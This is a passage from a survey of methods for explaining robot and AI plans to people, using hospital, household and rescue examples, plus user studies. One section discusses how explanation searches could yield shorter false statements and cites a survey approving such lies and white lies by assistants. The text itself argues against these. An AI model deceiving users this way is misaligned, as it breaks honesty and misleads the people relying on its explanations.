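A constraint has to be added to the planning task in a form that an ordinary planner can handle. To force the ramp into the hospital plan, the program adds a new fact, has-done-ramp, which is false at the start. It changes the ramp action to make both has-done-ramp and at-ward true, and it changes the goal from {at-ward} to {at-ward, has-done-ramp}. Taking the lift no longer achieves the whole goal, so the only plan left is to take the ramp, which takes 9 minutes instead of the original plan's 7. This comparison answers "why not the ramp?" and, because there is only one ramp plan, also proves that the ramp is worse.

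When the nurse asks "Why not the corridor?", the program adds has-done-corridor in the same way, but the corridor action requires door-locked to be false. No action in the model unlocks the door, so the restricted task has no plan. Krarup and colleagues do not try to explain such failures. The nurse learns that the planner could not produce a corridor plan, but not the reason she needs, which is that the door is locked.

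She learns even less if she asks only "why did you take the lift?" The program treats this as asking why the plan uses the lift rather than not using it, so it forbids the lift, and the planner returns a plan that uses the ramp. The nurse learns that the lift saves two minutes over a route she had not asked about, and she still believes that the corridor would have saved three more. Each step of the computation is correct, but the program cannot infer from her question that she meant the corridor.

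Even a question that names its foil may not capture what the person wants to know. In the warehouse example, the original plan takes 20.003 minutes. If a user asks why a robot called Tom does not prepare a particular shelf, the program produces a plan of 23.004 minutes in which Tom prepares the shelf, which satisfies the constraint, but the shelf goes unused. Krarup and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version, which marks every fact that depends on the suggested action and requires at least one goal to be a marked fact. In the resulting plan, which takes 29.003 minutes, Tom carries a pallet to the shelf, puts it down, picks it up again and takes it to its real destination. This gives the shelf a role in the plan, but probably not the one the user had in mind.

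#### When the forced plan is better

Adding a constraint never lets an optimal planner find a lower-cost plan, because every plan for the constrained problem Π × φ is also a plan for Π. Many practical planners, however, return the best plan they can find in a limited time, so the plan they find under the constraint sometimes costs less than the original.

Krarup and colleagues often saw this when they tested their program on 840 randomly generated questions about twelve planning problems. On the harder problems, many of the forced plans were shorter than the originals. The largest improvement came from a problem about moving and stacking crates, where replacing one action cut the plan's duration by about a third (84.83 out of 256.171). The constraint had kept the planner out of a poor part of the search.

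If the forced plan is better, the user can adopt it, but it does not explain why the planner chose the original. Suppose the hospital has four hundred routes and the planner settles on one that takes 30 minutes. A nurse asks why the robot did not use a covered bridge, and the forced plan takes 22. Nothing in the planner's model makes the 30-minute route preferable. The planner chose it because its search missed the bridge, and this method cannot explain that because it does not examine how the planner searches. This also lets the method work with any planner that reads the same modelling language.

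A 35-minute bridge plan would not have shown the nurse that the bridge was slower, because the planner may have searched badly the second time as well and missed a 25-minute plan over the bridge. If a planner does not guarantee optimal plans, a side-by-side comparison therefore falls short of the verification that Chakraborti and colleagues require.

A time limit also makes it hard to interpret a failure. Krarup and colleagues gave the planner three minutes for most problems and six for the hardest. It found no plan for 86 of the 840 restricted tasks, and they could not tell whether any of these was impossible or just difficult. The failures included 30 of the 120 tasks that removed an action from the plan, which were used to answer "why is this action in the plan?", the question participants asked most. When the planner did find a plan, the median increase in planning time was below four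 seconds for every problem, though individual questions ranged from 245 seconds faster to 117 seconds slower.

#### Describing how two plans differ

The screen Krarup and colleagues designed shows both plans as lists of actions and uses colour to mark which actions are new, missing, rescheduled or unchanged. It also shows the costs, but users have to work out for themselves which differences matter. This is trivial in the hospital robot example, but two plans with fifty actions each could differ in many places that are irrelevant to the question.

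Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, turn such differences into sentences. Their program takes two finished plans and explains how they differ and which is better. It stores facts about the plans in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations that a computer can reason with. The program compares the plans' cost, expected duration and number of tasks one at a time, deletes the facts the plans share, and groups the rest into sentences joined by words such as "while".

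In their example, someone asks a robot for a drink, and it can bring either tea or cola. The tea plan has 6 tasks, a cost of 27 and a duration of 27 seconds. The cola plan has 8 tasks, a cost of 59 and a duration of 59 seconds. The tea plan is better on every quality, so the program concludes that it is the better plan. The text it produces gives the two costs and lists the tasks that differ, but does not mention that the cola plan costs more because the cola is further away.

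A plan counts as better only if it beats the other on all three qualities. The lift plan has a lower cost and is faster than the ramp plan, but each consists of a single task, so the program would report these three comparisons without calling either plan better overall. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues offer the rule as an example and expect users to replace it, perhaps with one that gives more weight to cost. Whoever chooses the rule decides what the robot will call better, and the guarantee covers only the reasoning that follows from that choice.

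Presentation gets more attention in this method than in the others. It offers three levels of detail, which Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tested on thirty pairs of plans. They estimated listening times from word counts, assuming 160 words a minute.

| Level | What it covers | Average number of facts | Time to listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the two plans compare | 3.8 | 9 seconds |
| 2 | Also their tasks and qualities | 44.3 | 1 minute 41 seconds |
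| 3 | Also details of those tasks and qualities | 91.3 | 4 minutes 19 seconds |

Describing each plan separately at the third level would take about 13 minutes, so leaving out shared facts saves a lot of time. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues still consider four minutes too long for normal interaction and suggest starting with the shortest version and adding detail on request. The levels differ in content as well as length. The tests measured the texts, not their effect on people. A readability formula put most of the texts at college level, which might be too difficult for some hospital visitors.

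### Finding goals that clash

People often want more than a plan can deliver, and then ask why the planner left something out or what they would have to give up to include it. Rebecca Eifler and colleagues developed a way to answer the first question using conflicts between goals, and Fouilhé and colleagues extended it to five more kinds of question.

Let *R* be the set of goals that a person would like to achieve, and let Π(*C*) be the planning task whose goals are the set *C*. Two definitions are needed:

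- A goal conflict is a set *C* ⊆ *R* such that Π(*C*) has no plan, but Π(*C*′) has a plan for every smaller set *C*′ ⊂ *C*.
- A correction is a set *D* ⊆ *R* such that Π(*R* \ *D*) has a plan, but Π(*R* \ *D*′) has no plan for any smaller set *D*′ ⊂ *D*.

Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both have to happen in the evening, and there is time for only one. The only conflict is {cooking, match}. All three goals together are also impossible, but they are not a conflict because the other two are impossible even without shopping. There are two corrections, {cooking} and {match}. Giving up both would also work, but it is not a correction because giving up one is enough.

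The corrections are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if every member is needed. If the parent drops some goals but keeps every goal in one of the conflicts, the remaining goals are still impossible together, so the dropped goals must include at least one from each conflict. Dropping at least one goal from every conflict is also enough to make the remaining goals achievable, because any impossible set of goals contains a conflict, which we can find by removing goals until removing any more would make the rest achievable.

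If the parent also wants to visit a grandmother but has time for either the visit or the shopping, not both, there are two conflicts, {cooking, match} and {shopping, visit}. A correction contains one goal from each conflict, so there are four possible corrections: {cooking, shopping}, {cooking, visit}, {match, shopping} and {match, visit}.

#### Six questions about goals

Which answer the program computes depends on the question and the current plan. Suppose the plan includes shopping and the match, and the parent asks about cooking. For a why-not question, the program looks for conflicts made up entirely of goals that the plan achieves and goals that the question mentions. It then removes the mentioned goals. In symbols, if *T* is the set of goals that the plan achieves and *Q* is the set in the question, the answer consists of the smallest sets of the form

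*C* \ *Q*, where *C* is a conflict and *C* ⊆ *T* ∪ *Q*.

In this case *T* is {shopping, match} and *Q* is {cooking}. The conflict {cooking, match} qualifies, and removing cooking leaves {match}.

For a how question, the program starts from corrections instead. It ignores any correction that would give up a goal in the question, which rules out {cooking}. From the remaining corrections, it removes any goals that the plan already fails to achieve, so the answer is again {match}. The first four rows of the table start from this plan. In the last two rows, there is no plan because the parent has insisted on all three activities.

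| Question | Computed answer | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Why not: why is cooking left out? | {match} | It conflicts with the match. |
| What if: what happens if we insist on cooking? | {match} | You could no longer go to the match. |
| Can: can we cook as well? | {match} | No. |
| How: how could we cook? | {match} | Give up the match. |
| Why is there no plan? | {cooking, match} | You cannot do both. |
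| How can we get a plan? | {cooking} or {match} | Give up either one. |

The program uses the same computed result to answer the why-not, what-if and can questions, and words it differently for each. The answers differ in content as well as presentation, because "no", the answer to the can question, leaves out the match, which the other two mention. "No" also depends on the unstated assumption that the parent will not give up anything already in the plan. A parent willing to skip the match might take it to mean that cooking is impossible.

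Two special cases need their own wording. If the plan includes only the match and the parent asks about shopping, no conflict qualifies, so the answer is that shopping can be added without giving up the match. If the plan includes only shopping and the parent asks about cooking and the match together, removing both from their conflict leaves the empty set, which means the two goals are impossible together whatever else the parent gives up.

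The goals can also be conditions on the whole course of a plan, such as never taking the children to the shop, so the method is not limited to lists of activities. But a conflict shows only which goals clash, not why. The set {cooking, match} leaves out the fact that both take up the evening. A parent who knows the family's timetable can work that out, but someone new to the household could not.

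#### Too many conflicts

Showing that a set of goals is a conflict requires proof that no plan achieves the whole set, as well as a plan for every smaller subset. A planner that runs out of time on a set of goals has not shown that they conflict. The number of conflicts can also grow exponentially with the number of goals. For example, if there are twenty activities that take an hour each and a day has ten free hours, any eleven activities form a conflict and any ten form a correction, which makes 167,960 conflicts and 184,756 corrections. Yet a person could understand the situation from being told that there is only time for ten activities.

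Less regular problems cannot be summarised so neatly. The family-afternoon task that Fouilhé and colleagues built for an experiment had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Every set that the program computes for a question is a correct answer, so there must be some way to choose among them. A program could choose the smallest, but giving up only the match may be worse for the parent than giving up both the shopping and a visit to the library. A ranking of the person's goals would help, but the conflicts do not contain one. Fouilhé and colleagues leave selection, summary and wording to a language model that stands between the user and these computations.

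### Finding the smallest change that makes a plan possible

A correction resolves an impossibility by giving up goals. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) describes an approach that keeps the goals and identifies what would have to be different about the situation. It applies when a planner finds no plan, either because the task is impossible or because its description is incomplete or wrong. An "excuse" is a change to the task that would make a plan possible, and the aim is to find the smallest such change. In the parent's case, where the correction was to skip the match, an excuse might be that the match would have to start two hours earlier.

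Seegebarth and colleagues summarise the method as making targeted modifications to the task and solving the new task with an optimal planner. In the hospital example, if the lift and the ramp are both out of service, no route is open. We can add an imaginary repair action to the model for each obstacle and set its duration to 1,000 minutes, far longer than any journey. An optimal planner is useful here because it will then use as few repairs as it can. Unlocking the door and taking the corridor takes 1,004 minutes, draining the service passage and using it takes 1,005, and the plans that repair the lift or the ramp take 1,007 and 1,009. The quickest plan unlocks the door, so the excuse is that the corridor door is locked.

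If this construction also allows an imaginary action that makes at-ward true, the planner will choose it, because its cost is 1,000 and it needs no journey. The excuse would then be that the robot is not already on the ward. This is technically the smallest change, but it is useless to anyone who wants the medicine. A good definition of an excuse must therefore exclude changes that only assert the goal.

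The choice of excuse should also depend on how difficult each repair is. Each of the four obstacles needs one repair, so the program can't choose between them by counting changes, and it picks the door only because the corridor is the shortest route. If the key is lost and a technician can restart the lift in five minutes, the lift is a better excuse, but the program can take this into account only if someone has put realistic estimates of difficulty into the model. Whichever obstacle it chooses, the excuse names one repair that would be enough, while the full reason for the failure is that all four routes are blocked. The excuse is more useful to someone who needs the medicine soon, and the full reason is more useful to someone investigating how the hospital lost every route at once.

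Excuses also fill the gap that Krarup and colleagues left. When the nurse asks "why not the corridor?", their program creates a task with no plan. A search for the smallest change that would make the task solvable, again excluding changes that only assert the goal, finds only one, which is to make door-locked false. With that change, the planner returns the 4-minute corridor route. The nurse learns that the door is locked and how much time unlocking it would save.

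The same search prevents the misleading omission in the abandoned-bed case. Unlocking the door alone is no longer enough to produce a plan, and neither is moving the bed, so the smallest change has to include both.

Göbelbecker and colleagues report that their algorithm finds excuses in reasonable time in practical settings. It outputs a set of changed facts but does not specify how to present them.

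## Formal methods that correct the recipient's model

The methods described so far give the nurse and the porter the same answer because they use only the planner's model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of explanation a soliloquy. A soliloquy can help an engineer who is debugging the planner and knows its model in detail. Most other people have a different model, in which the planner's best plan may look wasteful or even impossible. For example, a proof that no route beats seven minutes will not convince the nurse, who believes the corridor is open. The paper therefore proposes model reconciliation, which explains a plan by changing the recipient's model until the plan makes sense in it.

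### What counts as an explanation

We can write a model as a set of separate statements about which facts hold at the start, which facts the goal requires, and what each action needs, changes and costs. Let M be the planner's model and H the recipient's model, meaning the program's estimate of what the recipient thinks M contains. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in M, or infinity if π does not work in M, and C*(M) is the cost of an optimal plan in M.

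Suppose that π is optimal in M but not in H. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define an explanation as a set of edits E that meets two conditions:

1. Each edit adds to H a statement that M contains, or deletes from H a statement that M lacks.
2. The plan is optimal in the edited model: C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E).

If the recipient names a foil, the plan only has to work in the edited model and cost less there than the foil.

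The nurse's model differs from the planner's in three statements: the corridor door is locked, a service passage exists, and the passage is flooded. (When one model lacks an action, Sreedharan and colleagues give it a dummy version with a precondition that nobody can meet. Learning that the passage exists then amounts to deleting that precondition.) The three differences give eight possible models, from the nurse's current beliefs to full agreement with the planner.

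| What the nurse learns | Best route in her model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Corridor, 4 minutes |
| Door locked | Lift, 7 minutes |
| Passage exists | Corridor, 4 minutes |
| Passage flooded | Corridor, 4 minutes |
| Door locked, passage exists | Passage, 5 minutes |
| Door locked, passage flooded | Lift, 7 minutes |
| Passage exists, passage flooded | Corridor, 4 minutes |
| All three | Lift, 7 minutes |

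The full explanation lists every difference between the two models. It always works, because it turns the recipient's model into the planner's, but listing the differences between a specialist's model and a visitor's could take hundreds of statements.

A minimally complete explanation is a smallest set of edits to the recipient's model that makes the plan optimal in that model. For the nurse, it is the single fact "the door is locked". For the porter, who already knows about the door, it is "the passage is flooded".

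The nurse's short explanation works partly because she doesn't know about the service passage. If a colleague later mentions it, she will think the robot ignored a 5-minute route and doubt the plan again. A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. It is a smallest set of edits to the recipient's model that makes the plan optimal and keeps it optimal whichever of the remaining differences the recipient learns about later. For the nurse, it would say that the door is locked and the passage is flooded.

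The flood and the existence of the passage are separate statements in the model, but the spoken sentence "the service passage is flooded" conveys both. The number of edits is therefore only a rough guide to how much a person hears.

A monotonic explanation does not always extend the short one. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room. "Moving requires a tucked arm" is enough to make the plan optimal in her model. If she then learns that moving also requires crouching, she will think the plan lacks a step, because she does not know that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. The monotonic explanation is that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch,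 with no mention of the requirement for a tucked arm.

A simpler method would compare the two models only on the actions in the plan. It would find no difference in the nurse's case, because her model and the planner's match on the lift. Her mistake is about a route the robot did not take.

### Searching through the models

A program finds a minimally complete explanation by editing the recipient's model one change at a time, trying smaller sets of edits before larger ones. For each edited model, it computes the cost of an optimal plan and checks whether the original plan has the same cost. It first tries edits that concern the original plan or the plan the recipient expected. In the nurse's case, those edits concern the lift and the corridor, so the program soon reaches the locked door and stops.

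The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the planner's model and putting the recipient's mistakes back one by one. If the program puts back the nurse's belief that there is no passage, the lift is still the best route. If it puts back her belief that the door is open, the corridor becomes the best route. If it leaves her knowing about the passage but not the flood, the passage becomes the best route. If the plan is no longer the best under one set of mistakes, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. The largest set of mistakes that can safely remain is her ignorance of the passage, so the explanation corrects all the others.

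Both searches can be slow. Each extra difference doubles the number of models, so ten differences produce 1,024 models, and each check for optimality requires solving a planning problem. On four block-stacking problems, Sreedharan and colleagues' search for a minimally complete explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three statements. With ten differences, it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours.

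The result is much shorter than the full list for some tasks but not for others. Sreedharan and colleagues created a recipient's model by randomly deleting parts of the planner's model. One or two facts out of ten were enough in problems about an exploring rover, but problems about delivering packages required four or five out of five.

They also tried a faster search that replaces the check for optimality with three easier ones: the plan works in the edited model, either it appears to have a lower cost than before or the expected plan now fails, and every step contributes to the plan. These checks can stop the search too early. For example, a second nurse might know about the passage but not the flood, and think the corridor is open. The explanation "The door is locked" passes all three checks, because the lift plan works, the corridor plan fails and taking the lift achieves the goal. But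 she will now ask why the robot did not use the passage.

### The same idea in logic

*A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022) restates model reconciliation without tying it to a planner. It represents each model as a knowledge base, which is a set of logical formulas. The planning agent's knowledge base is KBₐ, the human's is KBₕ, and the claim to explain, φ, follows from KBₐ but not from KBₕ. An explanation is a set of formulas ε ⊆ KBₐ that entails φ and makes φ follow from KBₕ once KBₕ is updated with ε. The update adds ε to KBₕ and removes enough of the human's old formulas to avoid a contradiction. For instance, when the nurse accepts that the door is locked, she has to give up her belief that it is open.

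This formulation separates whether a plan is valid from whether it is optimal, and a recipient may doubt either. A plan is valid if the formulas allow at least one course of events in which it runs and reaches the goal. A valid plan is also optimal if no possible course of events reaches the goal in fewer steps. In Vasileiou and colleagues' example, a plan switches a generator on and then off, but the user does not know about the action that switches it off. She thinks the plan is impossible, so showing her that it is the shortest would not help until she learned about that action.

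The definition counts steps, so we would have to treat each minute as a step to compare the hospital's routes. The framework also covers hybrid planning, in which quantities such as fuel change continuously, but there it explains only validity. Sarwar notes that optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve the problem in every case, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

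Several explanations may satisfy the definition, so Vasileiou and colleagues rank them with a cost function. They propose three such functions, which count the formulas in the explanation, the formulas that are new to the recipient, and the literals (basic statements or their negations). Suppose that φ is "the corridor is blocked" and that the knowledge base records φ as a formula of its own. Suppose also that an abandoned bed stands in the corridor behind the locked door, and that the nurse knows robots cannot pass locked doors but not that they cannot pass beds.

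| Explanation | Formulas | New to the nurse | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is locked, and a locked door blocks the corridor | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A bed is in the corridor, and a bed blocks the corridor | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The corridor is blocked | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three cost functions, only the count of new formulas depends on what the nurse knows, and only it ranks the door above the bed. The other two rank "the corridor is blocked" first, which repeats the claim. Vasileiou and colleagues compare such trivial explanations to a parent's "because I said so" and think people seldom want them, but none of the three functions excludes them. A designer would have to exclude them separately, just as a designer of excuses has to exclude changes that only assert the goal.

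### Coarser models and unfamiliar concepts

The nurse has the concepts she needs but is wrong about some of the facts. Other recipients think about the task in less detail than the planner does, and correcting every difference would give them too much information. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018) handles this case by arranging simplified versions of the planner's model in a lattice, a network that runs from the most detailed version to the simplest. Each step down removes one property from the model. The recipient's version is somewhere in the lattice, but the robot has no information about which one it is.

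The recipient's foils, the alternative plans she asks about, help to identify what her model leaves out. Suppose a planetary rover can sample rock only when its battery is above 75%, and she asks why it did not take the sample first. That plan would work in a model without batteries, so her question suggests that her model omits them. The explanation adds the battery to her model, along with the actions that need charge and those that change it. It leaves out other details if they aren't needed to show that the foil fails. An engineer whose model already includes the battery would propose different foils, so the explanation would cover different properties.

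Such a lattice still uses the planner's own concepts. *Bridging the Gap*, the earlier work in which users supplied their own concepts for Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban, covers recipients who do not share them. The program then has to work out when a user's concept applies to a situation, whereas with a shared vocabulary it can look up whether the door is locked. Because the program can misjudge when a user's concept applies, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* computes a confidence for the explanation along with the explanation itself.

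### Explaining an odd plan or choosing an expected one

A robot can sometimes avoid the need for an explanation by doing what people expect. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner weigh the two options while it is still choosing a plan. It looks for a plan π and a set of edits E such that π works in the planner's model and is optimal in the recipient's edited model. Among these pairs it chooses the one with the lowest value of

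|E| + α × (C(π, M) − C*(M)).

The first term is the number of facts the robot has to convey. The bracketed term is how much more the chosen plan costs than the planner's best plan, and α is the weight on that difference.

Suppose a visitor knows that the corridor is locked, has never heard of the service passage and wrongly believes that the lift is broken, so he expects the robot to take the ramp. If the robot takes the ramp, it loses two minutes but has nothing to explain, for a score of 2α. If it takes the lift and tells him that the lift works, the score is 1. The robot therefore takes the ramp when α is below one half and the lift when α is above it. It has no such choice in the nurse's case, because the corridor she expects it to use is locked.

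Conforming makes sense when communication is difficult, as it is for a rover on Mars. In a hospital, the formula has two weaknesses. It counts only one trip, although the visitor needs to hear about the lift only once and the ramp adds two minutes every time. It also accepts a plan that looks optimal only because the recipient is mistaken. Seeing the robot take the ramp confirms the visitor's false belief about the lift, even though nobody has told him anything untrue.

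*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats explaining as an action that the planner can include in the plan. In one example, a robot in a damaged building has a human commander with an outdated map. The robot can take its own best route and correct two of her beliefs about which paths are open, or it can say nothing and use a passage they both know about, after the laborious task of clearing rubble. The silent plan is optimal in neither the robot's model nor the commander's. Ordinary actions can also inform people, so a robot that demonstrates a skill may not need to describe it first. Finding a plan that works in both models, without requiring the best one, is no harder in the worst case than ordinary planning (both are PSPACE-complete).

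### Whether the assumptions hold

Model reconciliation needs a record of what the recipient believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that this is unrealistic for robots that help people at home, because nobody wants to describe their whole mental model to a machine, and people may not realise that the robot is unaware of some object. If the record is wrong, an explanation can be provably complete for the recorded beliefs but still not suit the actual recipient. For example, a program that mistook the porter for the nurse would tell him about a door he had locked himself. Proposed solutions include finding one explanation that works for every model the recipient might have, asking the recipient questions first, and comparing the robot's knowledge with what the person says instead of storing a model of the person.

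An explanation that covers several possible models can also serve several people at once, such as the nurse and the porter. Separate messages would be shorter, but they would give the two different accounts of the same trip. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that this could cause confusion and reduce their trust in the robot.

The method also assumes that people plan perfectly with whatever they believe. This is harmless when there are four routes, but if there were four hundred, the program would have nothing to add for a nurse who had the right facts but could not work out the best route from them. In Sreedharan and colleagues' user study, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already optimal on their map, which suggests that this problem occurs in practice.

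Their suggested remedy is to accept any plan whose cost in the recipient's model is within some margin δ of the best. That fits people who overlook small differences, but too wide a margin would stop the program from giving explanations that people want. The nurse thinks the lift is three minutes slower than the corridor. With a margin of four minutes, the program would give her no explanation, although she has just asked for one. Another suggestion is to compare the plan only with the few best alternatives that the recipient is likely to consider. This demands less of her, but the program then has to predict which alternatives those are.

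These methods also assume that the recipient is the one who is mistaken. Vasileiou and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent's knowledge base is correct and complete, and that only the human's can contain errors. If someone unlocked the corridor door ten minutes ago and the robot's knowledge base still lists it as locked, the program will "correct" a nurse who was right. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, objects that such definitions lack a clear logical justification, and uses a logic that separates what is true from what an agent believes. Belle treats the user's knowledge as the truth, and an explanation may consist of what the agent would have to learn, or do differently, to reach the goal. For example, the nurse could tell the robot that the door is unlocked. This reverses the assumption rather than removing it, since users can also be out of date, as the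 nurse was when she first asked about the corridor.

### False statements from the same search

These explanations stay true to the planner only because the search requires every edit to agree with the planner's model. If a designer removes that requirement, the program can return statements that contradict that model, and there will often be a reason for this, because a false statement may be shorter.

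The nurse, for example, needs two true facts before the plan is safe from later doubts. The single false statement "the lift takes 3 minutes" has the same effect. It makes the lift seem faster than the corridor she believes is open, and the lift still seems fastest if she hears about the 5-minute passage. The lie is the better explanation by the standards of completeness, brevity and resistance to doubt about other routes, and she would discover it only by timing the lift.

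Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, describe a similar case in a search-and-rescue team. Rubble in several places has forced one member to take a winding route, and a truthful explanation would have to list every blockage. Falsely saying that one particular door is blocked would explain the route in fewer words. They asked 147 people whether this lie would be acceptable. About 60% approved when the listener was a robot. Once participants learned that the listener would probably find out, approval disappeared for human listeners but persisted for robots. The survey is weak support for lying to people because the scenario was hypothetical and participants judged it as the speaker or as an onlooker, never as the person deceived.

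The same survey included a true alternative to lying, in which the speaker could say that the left and right parts of the building were not connected on the upper side of the map. This statement is true but not faithful, because nobody had reasoned in those terms when planning the route. With a human teammate, more than half of the participants approved of it and only 15% objected. A designer who wants a short explanation can therefore often look for a more general truth before considering a lie.

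People who defend useful lies usually argue that the lies are for the listener's own good. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) imagines a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get her to eat healthily. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such cases with doctors who withhold bad news or prescribe placebos, but note that support for these practices has declined among both doctors and patients. Placebos depend on trust, which declines as patients learn of the practice, and patients who haven't been told the truth cannot properly consent. Chakraborti and Kambhampati add that people and machines generally lack the shared understanding of roles that once made such deception tolerable in medicine.

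Keeping the requirement is an effective response to deliberate falsehood, and it makes explanations only somewhat longer. But explanations that are true but selective can still leave false beliefs in place. After hearing only that the door is locked, the nurse still thinks the hospital has three routes. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that a robot could be accused of lying by omission if it asks what someone believes so that it can say less.

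### Why this is fitting to knowledge

The search uses only the two models and the plan, so two nurses with the same beliefs but opposite tastes get the same edits. The output is a list of entries such as "the starting state includes door-locked", which another program has to turn into a sentence or a picture. Sreedharan and colleagues say their work concerns the content of explanations rather than the delivery.

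The recipient's preferences can help choose between equally small explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues report that people tended to prefer explanations about the effects of actions to logically equivalent ones. A designer can build in this preference by giving some edits a lower penalty than others. If the penalties only break ties, they select among explanations that are already true to the planner and complete. If they count for more, the recipient may get a longer explanation than she needs, but it must still meet both conditions.

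Preferences about the plan itself are harder to handle. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* notes that a user's preferences and criteria could count as part of her model, in which case reconciliation would apply to them too. For example, a nurse might want robots to keep out of the lift so that patients can use it. If she thinks the planner already gives priority to patients, telling her that it minimises time corrects her mistaken belief. If she knows what it minimises and objects, her model needs no correction, and she needs a way to change the planner's model, such as adding a constraint that the robot must use the ramp.

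## What people ask: surveys, interviews and systems in use

Most of the formal methods answer why-questions about plans. Surveys and interviews can show how often people ask such questions, what else they want to know, and whether a program with access to the planner's model could tell them.

### Questions about household robots

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people recruited through Prolific. The 22 scenarios were 15 short videos of robots doing chores such as folding clothes or cooking, and seven written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. Each participant saw four or five videos and two reports. Participants wrote down what they would want to ask the robot about its behaviour, and what else such a robot should be able to answer. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it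 was that a robot could answer each question.

One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person re-sorted 96 of them and agreed with the first on 79%. Some disagreements had no clear solution. For example, "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks" could be a question about the robot's abilities or about the forks.

The last column of the table gives the likely source of an answer if a planner controls the robot.

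| Question about | Share | Where an answer would come from |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot did, and how (execution details) | 21.4% | A log of the task |
| What it is able to do | 12.6% | A list of abilities, or a model that predicts them |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | The log, compared with what the user expected |
| Why it acted as it did | 9.8% | The plan and the planner's model |
| The state of the surroundings | 8.1% | Sensors and recorded observations |
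| Times and durations | 6.5% | The log, or the planner's model for future tasks |
| How it knew something | 6.4% | Records of what it sensed, learned or was told |
| Its beliefs, feelings and opinions | 6.2% | Stored beliefs, but nothing for feelings |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | The planner's model, if it covers the problem |
| How it decided | 5.4% | The decision procedure |
| What it will do next | 4.3% | The plan |
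| Technical workings | 2.7% | Documentation |

Only 28% of the why-questions named a foil, so fewer than 3% of all the questions were explicitly contrastive. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that a robot could often work out the foil. If someone asks why the robot packed an orange, it can compare the orange with the other fruit on the table. Such a comparison would not help the nurse who asks why the hospital robot took the lift, because the corridor she has in mind was not among the robot's options.

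Participants also rated why-questions lower than most other categories. After adjusting for differences between participants and between scenarios, Wachowiak and colleagues estimated an average importance of 4.01 for questions about potential problems, the highest of the 12 categories. Why-questions came second to last at 3.58, just above questions about beliefs and feelings at 3.53. These gaps are small. The top and bottom categories differ by 0.48, which is less than the standard deviation between participants' general levels of rating (0.58). Participants also rated only the questions they had written themselves. Few of the scenarios involved a failure, and people may care more about why a robot did something when it has just failed.

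The questions varied with experience. Participants rated their own experience of robots from 1 to 7. The 76 who chose 3 or less devoted 23.3% of their questions to execution details and 9.8% to the surroundings, compared with 15.7% and 3.1% for the 24 who chose 4 or more. The more experienced group devoted a larger share to potential problems (by 4.6 percentage points) and to how the robot decides (by 3.5 points). Even this group had limited expertise, since only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot. The comparison suggests that novices and experienced users ask different questions, but not that they need different answers to the same question.

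### Questions the planner's model can and cannot answer

Questions in several of these categories can be answered without an explanation method. If a nurse asks when the hospital robot left the pharmacy, the robot only has to look up the time, but it must already have been set up to record it. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without such records may invent an answer.

Questions about potential problems were a small share of the total but were rated highest, and a planner is well suited to answering them. Of these 118 questions, 77 were about what would happen in a hypothetical situation. When the nurse asks what the robot would do if the lift broke down, a program can remove the lift from the planner's model, plan again, and answer that the robot would take the ramp and need 9 minutes instead of 7. This is the same kind of computation as forcing an alternative into a plan,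 but it changes the situation rather than the robot's choice.

The planner can answer only if its model covers the problem. If she asks how the robot avoids spilling the medicine, the planner cannot explain, because its model describes only routes and doors. Another 37 questions in the category asked how the robot makes sure that it does a task correctly.

The model also tends to lack the information needed to answer questions about how the robot knew something. Participants rated these questions 0.37 points above why-questions. The hospital planner's model records that the corridor door is locked, but not whether that information came from a sensor, a database or a porter. A program could prove that the locked door rules out the corridor without being able to tell the nurse how recent the information is.

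### From kitchens to factories and space missions

The videos came from public demonstrations in which people controlled the robots remotely or the robots followed learned behaviour. The survey is therefore evidence of what people want to know when they watch a robot, whatever controls it, but not of what they would ask about an explicit plan with stated goals and costs.

People's questions also depend on what they have already seen. People asked about execution details in 36% of their questions about the written reports but only 16% of those about the videos, because the videos had already shown these details. A factory scheduler who has the whole plan on a screen would presumably ask even fewer questions about execution.

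The participants watched each robot do a task once, mostly with no other people taking part, and had no responsibility for the result. Professional users often set the goals and constraints themselves, see the plan before anyone carries it out, and can change it. They also work with the same planner for months, so they no longer need to ask what it can do, but may ask why today's plan differs from yesterday's. For designers of planners for professional users, the survey's list of categories is therefore likely to be more useful than its percentages.

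### Interviews with professional users

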